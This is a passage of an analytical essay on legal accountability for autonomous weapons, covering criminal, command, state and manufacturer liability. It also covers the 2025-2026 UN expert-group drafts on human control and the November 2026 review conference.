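How certain a commander can be of a wrong strike also depends on the number of other vehicles. In the worked strike, the munition misread 2% of 490 other vehicles. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong selection is 1 − 0.98^490, or more than 99.99%. With only 40 other vehicles, it is about 55%. A commander who knew these figures would be practically certain of a wrong strike in the first case, but aware only of a serious risk in the second. Her lawyers could still argue that she directed the attack at missile launchers and that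 the other strikes were mistakes. In either case, she would be safer from conviction if she had never asked for the error rate, which gives commanders a perverse incentive not to ask.

The difficulty is older than autonomous weapons. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and attacked it, killing 42 people. US investigators found breaches of the law of armed conflict but no war crime, because nobody had meant to attack a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people and charged none of them.

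A commander's failure to take precautions breaches humanitarian law, but neither treaty makes it a war crime in itself, so prosecutors cannot simply charge her with carelessness. A court may still treat the failure as evidence that she meant to hit civilians. Some states' national laws go further and punish certain war crimes committed through negligence.

### An operator who does nothing

Suppose an operator sees the munition turn towards the bus, has time to abort, and does nothing. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), the rule that a failure to act can count as committing a crime seems to cover only crimes defined by their result. The crime in Additional Protocol I requires a result, death or serious injury, whereas the crime in the Rome Statute consists of directing the attack, whether or not anyone dies. The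 operator is therefore easier to prosecute under national laws based on the protocol than at the ICC. The states that drafted the Rome Statute considered a general rule on omissions but could not agree on one.

Under the protocol's definition, prosecutors must prove that the attack caused the deaths, and Bo and colleagues warn that opaque software could make this harder.

Treating autonomy as a spectrum has some legal importance, because an operator can be guilty of failing to stop a strike only if she could have stopped it. If an army removes the abort switch, its operators can no longer be prosecuted on this ground.

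### Whether a munition can be a subordinate

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective control. The prosecution must prove that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes, and that she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent them or have the offenders punished. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so this route seems to avoid the problem of intent.

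Buchan and Tsagourias want to apply command responsibility to autonomous weapons. They think a commander cannot be said to intend or know about a crime that results from a weapon's own targeting decisions in a changing environment, so they propose treating the weapon as her subordinate. Soldiers and weapons both act with some independence inside a system of planning, orders, supervision and correction. The commander controls soldiers through training and personal authority, and weapons through technical means. Buchan and Tsagourias write about cyber weapons, but their reasoning would also cover the munition. Bo and colleagues report that, on this account, the commander could be negligent if she knew that a software update would make the weapon more accurate and did not install it.

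The main objection is that Article 28 requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. A crime requires a guilty mind, which a munition does not have, and the ICC can try only natural persons. The commander also could not punish the munition afterwards. The comparison with soldiers is a good argument for a duty to supervise weapons, but it does not satisfy Article 28's requirement that a subordinate committed a crime.

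Command responsibility doesn't always apply, even when the subordinate is human. If a lieutenant launched the munition and honestly mistook the bus for a tank, he committed no war crime, so his colonel cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one. The doctrine works best where the lieutenant deliberately used the munition against civilians and the colonel ignored the warning signs.

Command responsibility also requires effective control, which Buchan and Tsagourias think a commander keeps if she can monitor the weapon in real time, change its instructions and abort its mission. But their example of a highly autonomous weapon is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility and could not communicate with its operators after its release. Unless control before release is enough, command responsibility would cover closely supervised weapons but not the most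 autonomous ones, for which they wanted it.

### Engineers and the crime they would have to aid

The Rome Statute also punishes people who assist a war crime, including by providing the means to commit it. If an engineer wrote the target profile that matched the bus, her work could count as assistance even though she was far away and finished it long before the strike. But prosecutors would face several obstacles.

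The first is that somebody else must normally have committed or attempted the crime. If the commander made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the engineer to assist. But an engineer who secretly programmed the munition to attack buses might be guilty as the main offender, because the statute covers people who commit a crime through another person, even an innocent one.

Timing is another obstacle, because a war crime must be connected with an armed conflict. Bo and colleagues explain that work the engineer finished in peacetime may not be connected closely enough. Someone who updated the software during the war would be easier to prosecute.

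The prosecution must also prove that she acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Scholars disagree about whether it is enough that she knew the customer would use the munition against civilians, if she wanted only to keep her job. Other courts have treated knowledge as enough to convict suppliers. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied Zyklon B, and his deputy, because they knew that the SS was killing people with the gas. It acquitted the firm's technician after its legal adviser said that knowledge could not make him guilty if he had no influence over the supplies. A programmer on a large team might have a similar defence.

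Finally, prosecutors have to find the right person. Different teams may have labelled the data, trained the model and tested it, at different times and for different purposes, and the army may have changed the settings in the field. Without records of who changed what, prosecutors may be unable to link any individual to the fault.

### Tracing a strike back to people

Bo and colleagues spent a year studying how investigators could trace violations back to people, and interviewed government representatives and legal scholars. They found that governments had given the question little attention. States must investigate suspected war crimes, but no international rules prescribe how. States choose their own methods and rarely reveal much about them.

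Autonomous weapons could make some investigations easier. A log might record what the sensors detected, which profile the software matched and who last changed the settings. In 2018 Britain told other governments that such recordings might improve accountability. But investigators may not be able to tell from a log of inputs and outputs why a machine-learning model classified a bus as a tank, and those from outside the army may not get the log.

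Even complete logs would not show who should have prevented the error. Bo and colleagues therefore recommend that states set out in advance who decides what, from development to use, and what each person should know and foresee. An investigator could then compare what people did with what their jobs required. But governments still disagree about whether responsibility for complying with the law lies with one commander or is shared by many people.

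Bo and colleagues also want more administrative and safety inquiries, because many failures will be collective and involve no crime. The Tornado inquiry, for example, found faults in software, training and planning that a trial of the crew might never have uncovered. But a state can use an internal inquiry to avoid a prosecution, and critics already complain that such inquiries favour military sources over civilian ones and attribute too many deaths to regrettable accidents.

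Their most far-reaching conclusion is that a weapon that prevents an effective investigation would probably conflict with the duty to repress violations, so states should not develop or use it. This would make record-keeping a condition of a weapon's legality rather than just good practice. But they infer this conclusion from general duties, and no treaty rule yet requires a munition to keep a log.

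### Weapons reviews and later changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon and whether it causes unnecessary suffering or severe, lasting environmental damage. They also check whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects.

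The last question is the hardest to answer for autonomous weapons. Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5% of the time is indiscriminate, and the law doesn't set an error rate at which a weapon becomes so. The effect of an error rate depends heavily on the setting, as the example strike showed, so a review is more useful if it specifies where and how the army may use the weapon.

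The duty binds only parties to the protocol, because the rule is not generally recognised as customary law. The United States is not a party, but it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. A state that finds its own weapon unlawful does not have to tell anyone, so other governments can rarely know whether a review took place or what the result was.

There is some agreement that modifying an approved weapon requires a new review if the change alters its behaviour in a way that affects how the law applies. But it is unclear how a state should identify such changes. In practice, an army has to test every update before it can decide which ones need a legal review. A weapon that learns in the field may need continuous review, which few armies could carry out during a battle.

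Reviews can also provide evidence against individuals years later. If reviewers approve the munition only for open desert and the manual says so, a commander who launches it over a busy road cannot easily claim ignorance. This may prove only that she knew about a risk, in which case the dispute over recklessness arises again.

### When the state is responsible

A state can be held responsible even if no guilty individual is identified. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do and, where appropriate, liable to pay compensation for violations. A private company's conduct is attributed to the state only if the state directed, controlled or adopted it, but the state can breach its own obligations by failing to review the company's munition.

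A court would still have to find a breach, and hitting the bus might not be one. The rule of distinction forbids making civilians "the object of attack", which some lawyers think covers only deliberate attacks. Proportionality depends on the harm the attacker expected, not the harm that occurred. The United States has told other governments that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland says states are responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including those that result from malfunctions. These positions may be closer than they seem, since Switzerland still refers to unlawful acts.

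Whether a state is responsible therefore depends largely on how much care the law requires before a strike. If the testers knew that the software confused buses with tanks, and intelligence officers knew that buses used the road, one can reasonably argue that the state failed to take feasible precautions, even though no individual knew both facts. This is the main advantage of state responsibility over criminal law when many people contributed to a death.

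Bereaved families may get little from a claim against a foreign state. Their own government would normally have to bring it, and foreign courts generally grant states immunity for what their armed forces do in war. Payments often depend on diplomacy instead. After the Belgrade bombing, the United States paid $4.5 million for the dead and injured, and called the payment voluntary. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, but no court ruled on who had broken the law.

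### Compensation for lawful harm

In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a new category of "war torts", which would hold states responsible for serious violations of humanitarian law involving autonomous weapons, even if nobody had committed a war crime. Her 2022 version covers any weapon and would make states pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts in war. The families on the bus would need to show that the state's attack had harmed them, but not that anyone had been careless.

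The legal scholar Diego Mauri has also proposed a form of state liability for autonomous weapons. In international law, liability often means a duty to pay for harm even if the conduct that caused it was lawful. A 1972 treaty applies this idea to space objects by making the launching state pay for damage on the ground, even without proof of fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid Canada three million Canadian dollars.

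Such a scheme would give armies a financial reason to improve every stage of a weapon's life, and nobody would have to prove whose decision caused each error. In the example strike, narrowing the search area would reduce the expected number of claims by about 92%. Payments would have to be substantial, because a rich state might treat small ones as a routine cost. States would also have to accept a duty they have so far avoided.

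Human Rights Watch objected in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap* that compensation without fault is not real accountability, because it neither condemns nor punishes anyone. The objection is a fair reason to keep criminal law, but it doesn't justify leaving families uncompensated when no crime occurred.

### Suing the manufacturer

The families might also sue the company that made the munition. In the United States, the main obstacle is the government-contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). The co-pilot of a Marine helicopter had drowned after it crashed into the sea, and his father claimed that a badly designed escape hatch was to blame. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government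 about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

If the army approved the munition's design and its 2% error rate, and the software performed as promised, the company would have a strong defence. It would lose that defence if it knew that an update had raised the rate to 6% and told nobody. Machine learning makes it harder to establish whether the army approved the design, because an army may specify how often the software should recognise a tank but leave the training data to the company. If the data caused the error, the families could argue that the army had never approved the relevant part of the design.

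Companies have also relied on the combatant-activities exception, which bars claims against the US government for harm arising from combat. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, victims' families sued the government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in 1992.

The Supreme Court has since narrowed this protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) describes the case of Winston Hencely, a soldier wounded by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan in 2016. The bomber worked for Fluor, a military contractor, and Hencely sued the company, alleging that it had failed to supervise the bomber. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Court voted six to three to let the suit continue. It held that the exception protects a contractor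 only if its conduct "can fairly be treated as the military's own conduct or decision".

The dissenting judges feared that such suits would lead courts to scrutinise military decisions and would expose sensitive documents. Congress could restore the broader protection. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were likely to reconsider their prices and the risks they accept.

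The ruling was about supervising an employee, so its effect on weapons design is uncertain. Its reasoning would help the families most if the company had departed from its contract, for example by installing an update the army had not approved, and least if the army had knowingly accepted the error that killed their relatives.

### Whether existing law is enough

In *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch concluded that these routes leave an accountability gap for fully autonomous weapons. On criminal liability, Jain (2021) writes in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* that if an algorithm carries out the attack, or a person relies on one to carry it out, there may be no human with the state of mind that the crime requires.

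In his doctoral thesis, *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, Hughes (2020) argues that existing law is sufficient in most cases. He places the weapon at the centre of four "layers of control". Political leaders decide whether to fight with autonomous weapons, and procurement officials review them and approve their uses. Developers determine how the weapons recognise targets and civilians, and users decide how to employ them in an attack. The weapon acts only within the limits these people set, so in Hughes's view the law can treat them as acting through it. If each group applies the law correctly, the weapon should have only as much freedom as the law allows.

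This is a good account of where legal duties ought to lie, and it is practical because it does not depend on a new treaty, which Hughes considers unlikely. But treating the commander as acting through the munition does not show that she knew it would hit a bus. The layers help to establish whose act the strike was, but liability under Article 30 also depends on what that person had in mind. Hughes proposes a modest addition to the law for weapons reviewers, which suggests that the procurement layer lacks adequate rules.

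Human Rights Watch is therefore right that some deaths would lead to no conviction, but the Kunduz case shows that this already happens with human crews. Autonomy adds a more specific gap, as in Sparrow's example of an attack on surrendering soldiers. If a munition's software cannot recognise surrender, there may be no deliberate killing to prosecute, only earlier carelessness, which the Rome Statute does not generally punish. Making clear that recklessness is enough for the crime of attacking civilians would close part of this gap. It would not, and probably should not, cover an officer who reasonably trusted a report that turned out to be wrong.

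### Which stages carry legal duties

The lifecycle conception has legal force where a rule gives someone an enforceable duty at a particular stage. International law creates such duties unevenly.

| Stage | Main duty | Who answers for neglecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Political direction | A general duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law | The state, but its breach is hard to prove |
| Development | No general duty of care for engineers under war crimes law | The engineer only for serious complicity; the company if a civil suit succeeds |
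| Testing and purchase | A legal review of the weapon | The state, if it is a party to Additional Protocol I |
| Training | Instruction in the law, and access to legal advisers | The state |
| Launch and supervision | Distinction, proportionality and precautions | The state for a breach; individuals if they had the required state of mind |
| After use | Investigating suspected war crimes and prosecuting offenders | The state; commanders who fail to act on crimes by their forces |

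Individuals face the greatest risk of criminal liability at launch and during supervision, as supporters of attack-level control would expect. Earlier duties fall mainly on states, and other states rarely enforce them unless a violation on the battlefield follows. A minister who wrote an ambitious AI strategy, or an engineer who chose poor training data in peacetime, may have contributed to the deaths on the bus without breaching any duty that a court could enforce.

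National law and contracts can change this without a new treaty. If a purchase contract requires the supplier to report the munition's error rate after every update, the government can enforce that duty against a supplier that fails to report. Such a supplier would also find it harder to claim that the army had made the decision.

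## Where governments have placed human control in their rules

An engineer or a procurement official has few duties that a war crimes court could enforce. Governments have set out further duties in shared principles, national policies and, most recently, draft elements for an international instrument. None of these texts is a treaty, and they differ on who must do what and at which stage of a weapon's life.

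### The 2019 guiding principles

In November 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one principle, humans remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine, and states should consider this across the weapon's entire life cycle. Under another, people can interact with weapons in different ways at different stages, and the extent of that interaction should depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. The parties also called for a responsible chain of human command, legal review of new weapons, and risk assessment from design to deployment.

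The principles strengthened the standing of the 2018 touchpoints, but they assign tasks to hardly anyone. An army could follow them either by having an operator approve every target or by having a commander choose an area and launch the weapon. The clearest duty is the legal review, which the state must carry out. Governments with very different policies could all accept the principles, and later texts have reused much of their wording.

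### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones, and treats autonomous weapons with a supervising operator as a separate class. Designers must build all of them so that the people in command and at the controls keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over how they use force.

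In 2018 the United States explained to other governments what it means by appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It said the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the function within a weapon. Nobody has to control the weapon by hand, because judgement covers the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. A commander who sends a munition to search for enemy trucks could therefore exercise appropriate judgement even if no human sees the truck it hits.

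The testing duties are firmer. Before units receive an autonomous weapon, testers must show under realistic conditions that it works as intended against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A munition that has lost its radio link cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement.

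Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that target equipment, not people, to protect crewed bases and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks. The 2023 revision extended this exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent, but not the legal review.

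The directive therefore uses a threshold on the scale to decide how much scrutiny a weapon receives. A weapon that selects its own targets is allowed, but it needs more signatures. This is useful for responsibility, because an inquiry would know which officials to question. The weakness is that the department can change its own policy or cut its independent testers, as it did in 2025. In November 2026 the news agency AFP still summed up the American position with the phrase about appropriate judgement, in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*

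France also uses the word "appropriate". A French rear admiral told AFP that a military commander always exercises "appropriate control", whose scope varies with the weapon and the context. France bans fully autonomous weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones. In 2016 it defined fully autonomous weapons as those with no link to the chain of command. If it still uses that definition, the ban restricts it very little.

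### China's threshold

In 2022 China proposed that governments prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones. It described unacceptable weapons by the five features of its 2018 definition, which include indiscriminate killing, the ability to learn and the lack of any way to terminate the weapon. A weapon apparently must have all five to count as unacceptable.

This threshold is so far along the scale that almost no weapon would meet it, which leaves armies free to build nearly everything they might want. The Harpy selects its own target, but it searches only for radar signals and does not learn. A munition that kills indiscriminately and learns as it flies would escape the ban if its makers fitted a self-destruct timer. Any weapon with all five features would already be unlawful, because the law forbids indiscriminate weapons.

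China's description of acceptable weapons is much stricter. They may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend them at any time. A munition that loses contact with its operators because of enemy jamming would fail that condition, but it would not meet China's definition of an unacceptable weapon either. The proposal does not make clear how China would treat the large group of weapons that fit neither description, although this matters far more than its ban.

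### Three approaches in one draft

The United Nations expert group (GGE on LAWS), chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements for a possible instrument. Its *Rolling text*, dated 18 December 2025, combines a threshold, limits on use and duties across the life cycle.

The threshold bans the use of a weapon if it is inherently indiscriminate, or if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. Either ground is enough, so this ban covers more weapons than China's. The second ground depends on where and how people use the weapon, so the same munition might be acceptable over an isolated pier but forbidden over a town.

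The limits on use fall mainly on those in the chain of command. States should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself. They should also ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. Someone must be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it must have a mechanism such as self-destruction. The "and/or" means that a timer can replace a human's ability to recall the weapon.

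The life-cycle measures include testing with realistic simulations, training, steps to counter biased data and automation bias, and a new legal review after modifications that significantly affect targeting. The bans are categorical, but most of the limits and life-cycle measures are worded with "should".

Roff and Moyes would welcome the draft's limit on the number of engagements. But the draft gives no figure, so an army could allow one engagement or fifty and claim to have set a limit.

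### Which weapons the text covers

The December draft defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if a human has set the target's parameters, so specifying a type of truck for a munition to attack does not count as selecting the target.

On 4 September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its final report, the chair stated for the record how he understood the revised definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that whether a weapon meets the definition depends on what it can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on its purpose or primary function. Under that reading, Britain's Brimstone missile would probably have counted because it had an area-search mode, even when crews were using its laser-guided mode.

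He also distinguished between a specific group of targets, such as a formation that officers have identified, and a category of targets from which the weapon chooses. The Pentagon makes the same distinction between a particular tank formation and a model of tank. This distinction is sensible because it reflects how much the attackers know about what they will hit.

The definition excludes software that only recommends targets. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the agenda was "very narrow" for this reason, noting that American forces had engaged up to 1,000 targets a day in Iran. If Wood is right about where control lies, the result is odd, because the rules would cover a munition that a well-informed commander launches within tight limits but not software whose suggestions an officer hurriedly approves.

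### The order of three words

The drafts of December 2025 and July 2026 both called for "human judgement and control". The United States had already objected to such language in 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States argued that the term was new, that states understood it differently and that humanitarian law did not require it. It also opposed combining judgement and control into one standard.

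At the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the chair suggested "control and human judgment" instead. According to an automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest continuous human control over a weapon in operation. It said people can exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of a broader set of controls, and that focusing on a single point in the life cycle would miss the others.

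Pakistan replied that "control" without "human" might suggest that a machine could control itself, although only people limit a weapon's area or set its target profile. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) likewise urged states to put "human" before both nouns. The worry was reasonable but perhaps overstated, since the chair stated in the next sentence that human beings exercise the control.

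That sentence had more practical importance. It allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that an attack will comply with the law. Israel feared that this would require a human determination for every use, while Norway feared that a determination before activation would always be enough. Norway cited the duty of constant care for civilians, which requires attackers to reassess as circumstances change. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act, and added that a commander might satisfy the sentence in good faith without having any means of restraining the weapon afterwards.

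Norway, building on an Irish proposal, wanted people to keep the capacity to act on their judgements, including when they have to reassess. Singapore objected that similar wording implied constant control, and that nobody would have time to intervene meaningfully against missiles arriving within seconds. Norway answered that people need the capacity only when the law requires a judgement.

In the earlier bridge example, the risk is that a commander launches the weapon at noon and refugees are crossing the bridge by two o'clock.

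| Position | What people must do | What this would mean at the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Ensure a lawful result, if they wish through design and planning alone | Limits set at noon can be enough, if they prevent an unlawful strike |
| ICRC | Control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of the particular attack | The limits must keep the effects lawful, though nobody has to steer the weapon |
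| Norway | Make the judgements the law requires and be able to act on them | Someone must be able to reconsider and call off the strike |

Norway's answer to Singapore works well for a ship's gun because little that is legally relevant is likely to change in the few seconds before it fires. For the bridge, Norway's wording would require a working communications link or a much shorter flight. Norway's proposal is the closest of the three to attack-level control, but like the others, it accepts that people can contribute to control at various stages of the life cycle.

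Delegations also disagreed about whether the listed measures, such as limits on area and duration, were obligations. Canada and Israel said they were not, and Israel wanted the words "where appropriate" before the list. The ICRC considered the measures a minimum that every autonomous weapon needs, with details that vary from case to case. Norway praised the chair's wording because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan preferred a mandatory list but could accept the chair's wording as its second choice. The wording was deliberately ambiguous, which allowed both groups to join the consensus.

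### Targets that change their status

The ICRC regarded the July draft as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, urged states to keep the draft's definition, bans, control measures and testing requirements. It also proposed two additions that would go beyond existing humanitarian law.

The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations, because it might strike civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons.

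The second would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC supports this limit because other objects can lose their military status before the weapon strikes. An army might use a civilian bus to carry troops in the morning and return it to its owner by the afternoon. The December draft had a similar limit, allowing only "military objects" within a defined perimeter, but the July draft dropped it.

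This rule would have prevented the launch in the earlier example of the utility trucks, because those trucks were military objectives by use but not by nature. It would not have prevented the wrong selections in the search for missile launchers, because launchers are military by nature and the munition's errors came from its software. Compliance would still be easier to check than under a general duty to exercise judgement, since an investigator could fairly easily establish whether a target profile described a tank or an ordinary truck.

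### What the final report left out

Delegates adopted their report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, having stopped the clock the evening before. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) credits it with affirming that the law requires human control and judgement, but complains that Russia, the United States and others weakened provisions with wide support. The main changes from December were these:

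| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Manufacture and transfer of unlawful weapons | States refrain from both, with narrow exceptions | The chair removed the clause |
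| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at both stages | No reference to either |
| Ethics | Those in command give it due regard | No reference |
| Knowledge of the weapon | People understand its capabilities, limits and effects | People can understand its use and effects |

Human Rights Watch may go too far in describing the second change as a narrowing to humanitarian law only. The chair's description, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, refers to international law applicable in armed conflict. Norway had said that similar American wording should also cover human rights law wherever that law applies in war.

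In the last row, states would no longer have to ensure that people understand, only that they can. The chair explained on 3 September, according to a United Nations transcript, that understanding itself is difficult to ensure. Under the old wording, a state would have failed if one of its commanders never learned that her munition confuses two types of truck. The new wording might let the state reply that the information was in the manual.

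The July draft had also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC linked these properties to the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate, because nobody can predict what an unreliable weapon will do. On 3 September Armenia was still praising the draft's safeguards on reliability. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version refers to none of the four properties, which fits Austria's complaint that a few delegations proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

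The report still contains measures for various stages of the life cycle, but it no longer refers to design and development, when engineers have the most influence over a weapon's error rate.

### Who answers under the draft

The accountability clauses in the December draft began with the 2019 principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines. They then required states to ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of human command, and to have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve violations. States should also provide interfaces that people can understand, as well as instructions and training.

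The interfaces and training would help operators know what they are responsible for. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed them in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) because it believes that meaningful human control requires understanding the weapon, and that accountability requires such control. The clause on individual accountability ties it to states' existing duties under humanitarian law, so it does not settle the dispute over recklessness at the ICC.

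In September the chair reworded the closing clauses to reflect differences between states' obligations. He also reduced one of them, probably the clause on investigations, to its "essence" so that it would not interfere in internal matters. Neither the draft nor the chair's account of the changes includes Bo and colleagues' proposed duty to set out in advance who decides what.

Turkey then stated for the record that it had joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control at every phase of use. It added that "must" in the text only reflects obligations a state already has. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on this reading it would have fewer obligations than neighbours that are parties.

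The main disagreement is over whether a person must be able to act when an earlier judgement turns out to be wrong. There is less dispute about constant control. Norway and Pakistan both supported text that expressly ruled out requiring it, and the ICRC accepts that the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon.

### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group recommended that the parties endorse its elements and decide by consensus how to continue. By Human Rights Watch's count, 76 states by then supported negotiations on a binding instrument, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties (about 55%). Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand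 and Panama formally proposed negotiations, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

Any single party can block a decision, so a majority was not enough. The conference ended on 21 November, after talks through the night, with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The word "elaborate" leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding, since governments can elaborate a code of conduct as well as a treaty.

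The United States and Russia both opposed binding rules. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relays The Guardian, describes Russia as actively drawing out the talks. It reports that more than 100 states favour a treaty and lists Ukraine among those that supported or could accept a protocol. Ukraine holds this position while fighting a war in which, according to analysts cited by AFP, Russia has already used autonomous weapons.

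Russia endorses human control in principle but opposes new rules that would define it. In September, its delegate said that human control over how autonomous weapons function is an important element in complying with the law. But he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of control.

The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate. It reminded governments that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations a month earlier, Anews reported. It still wants binding bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the outstanding issues.

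### One launch under two readings

The compromise allows governments to defend opposite conclusions about the same launch. In a variation on the earlier case, a munition that nobody can recall spends two hours searching a town for a rocket launcher. The commander has also limited its search area, and it will destroy itself when the time is up.

Governments could cite the agreed phrase "control and human judgment" either to defend the launch or to object to it. One that shares Israel's view could defend it with the legal review, the test results, the commander's orders and her assessment of the expected effects, while one that shares Norway's view could accept all of those documents and still object because the commander could not act on what happened in the second hour.

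The text narrows the disagreement. Neither government could claim that the machine was responsible, and the first would find it hard to defend a launch without limits on area and time. But whether the launch was acceptable would still depend on whether the commander had to be able to stop the munition. If the experts adopt Norway's wording by 2028, such a munition would need a dependable link or a much shorter search, whereas Israel's wording would require only good planning and a lawful outcome.
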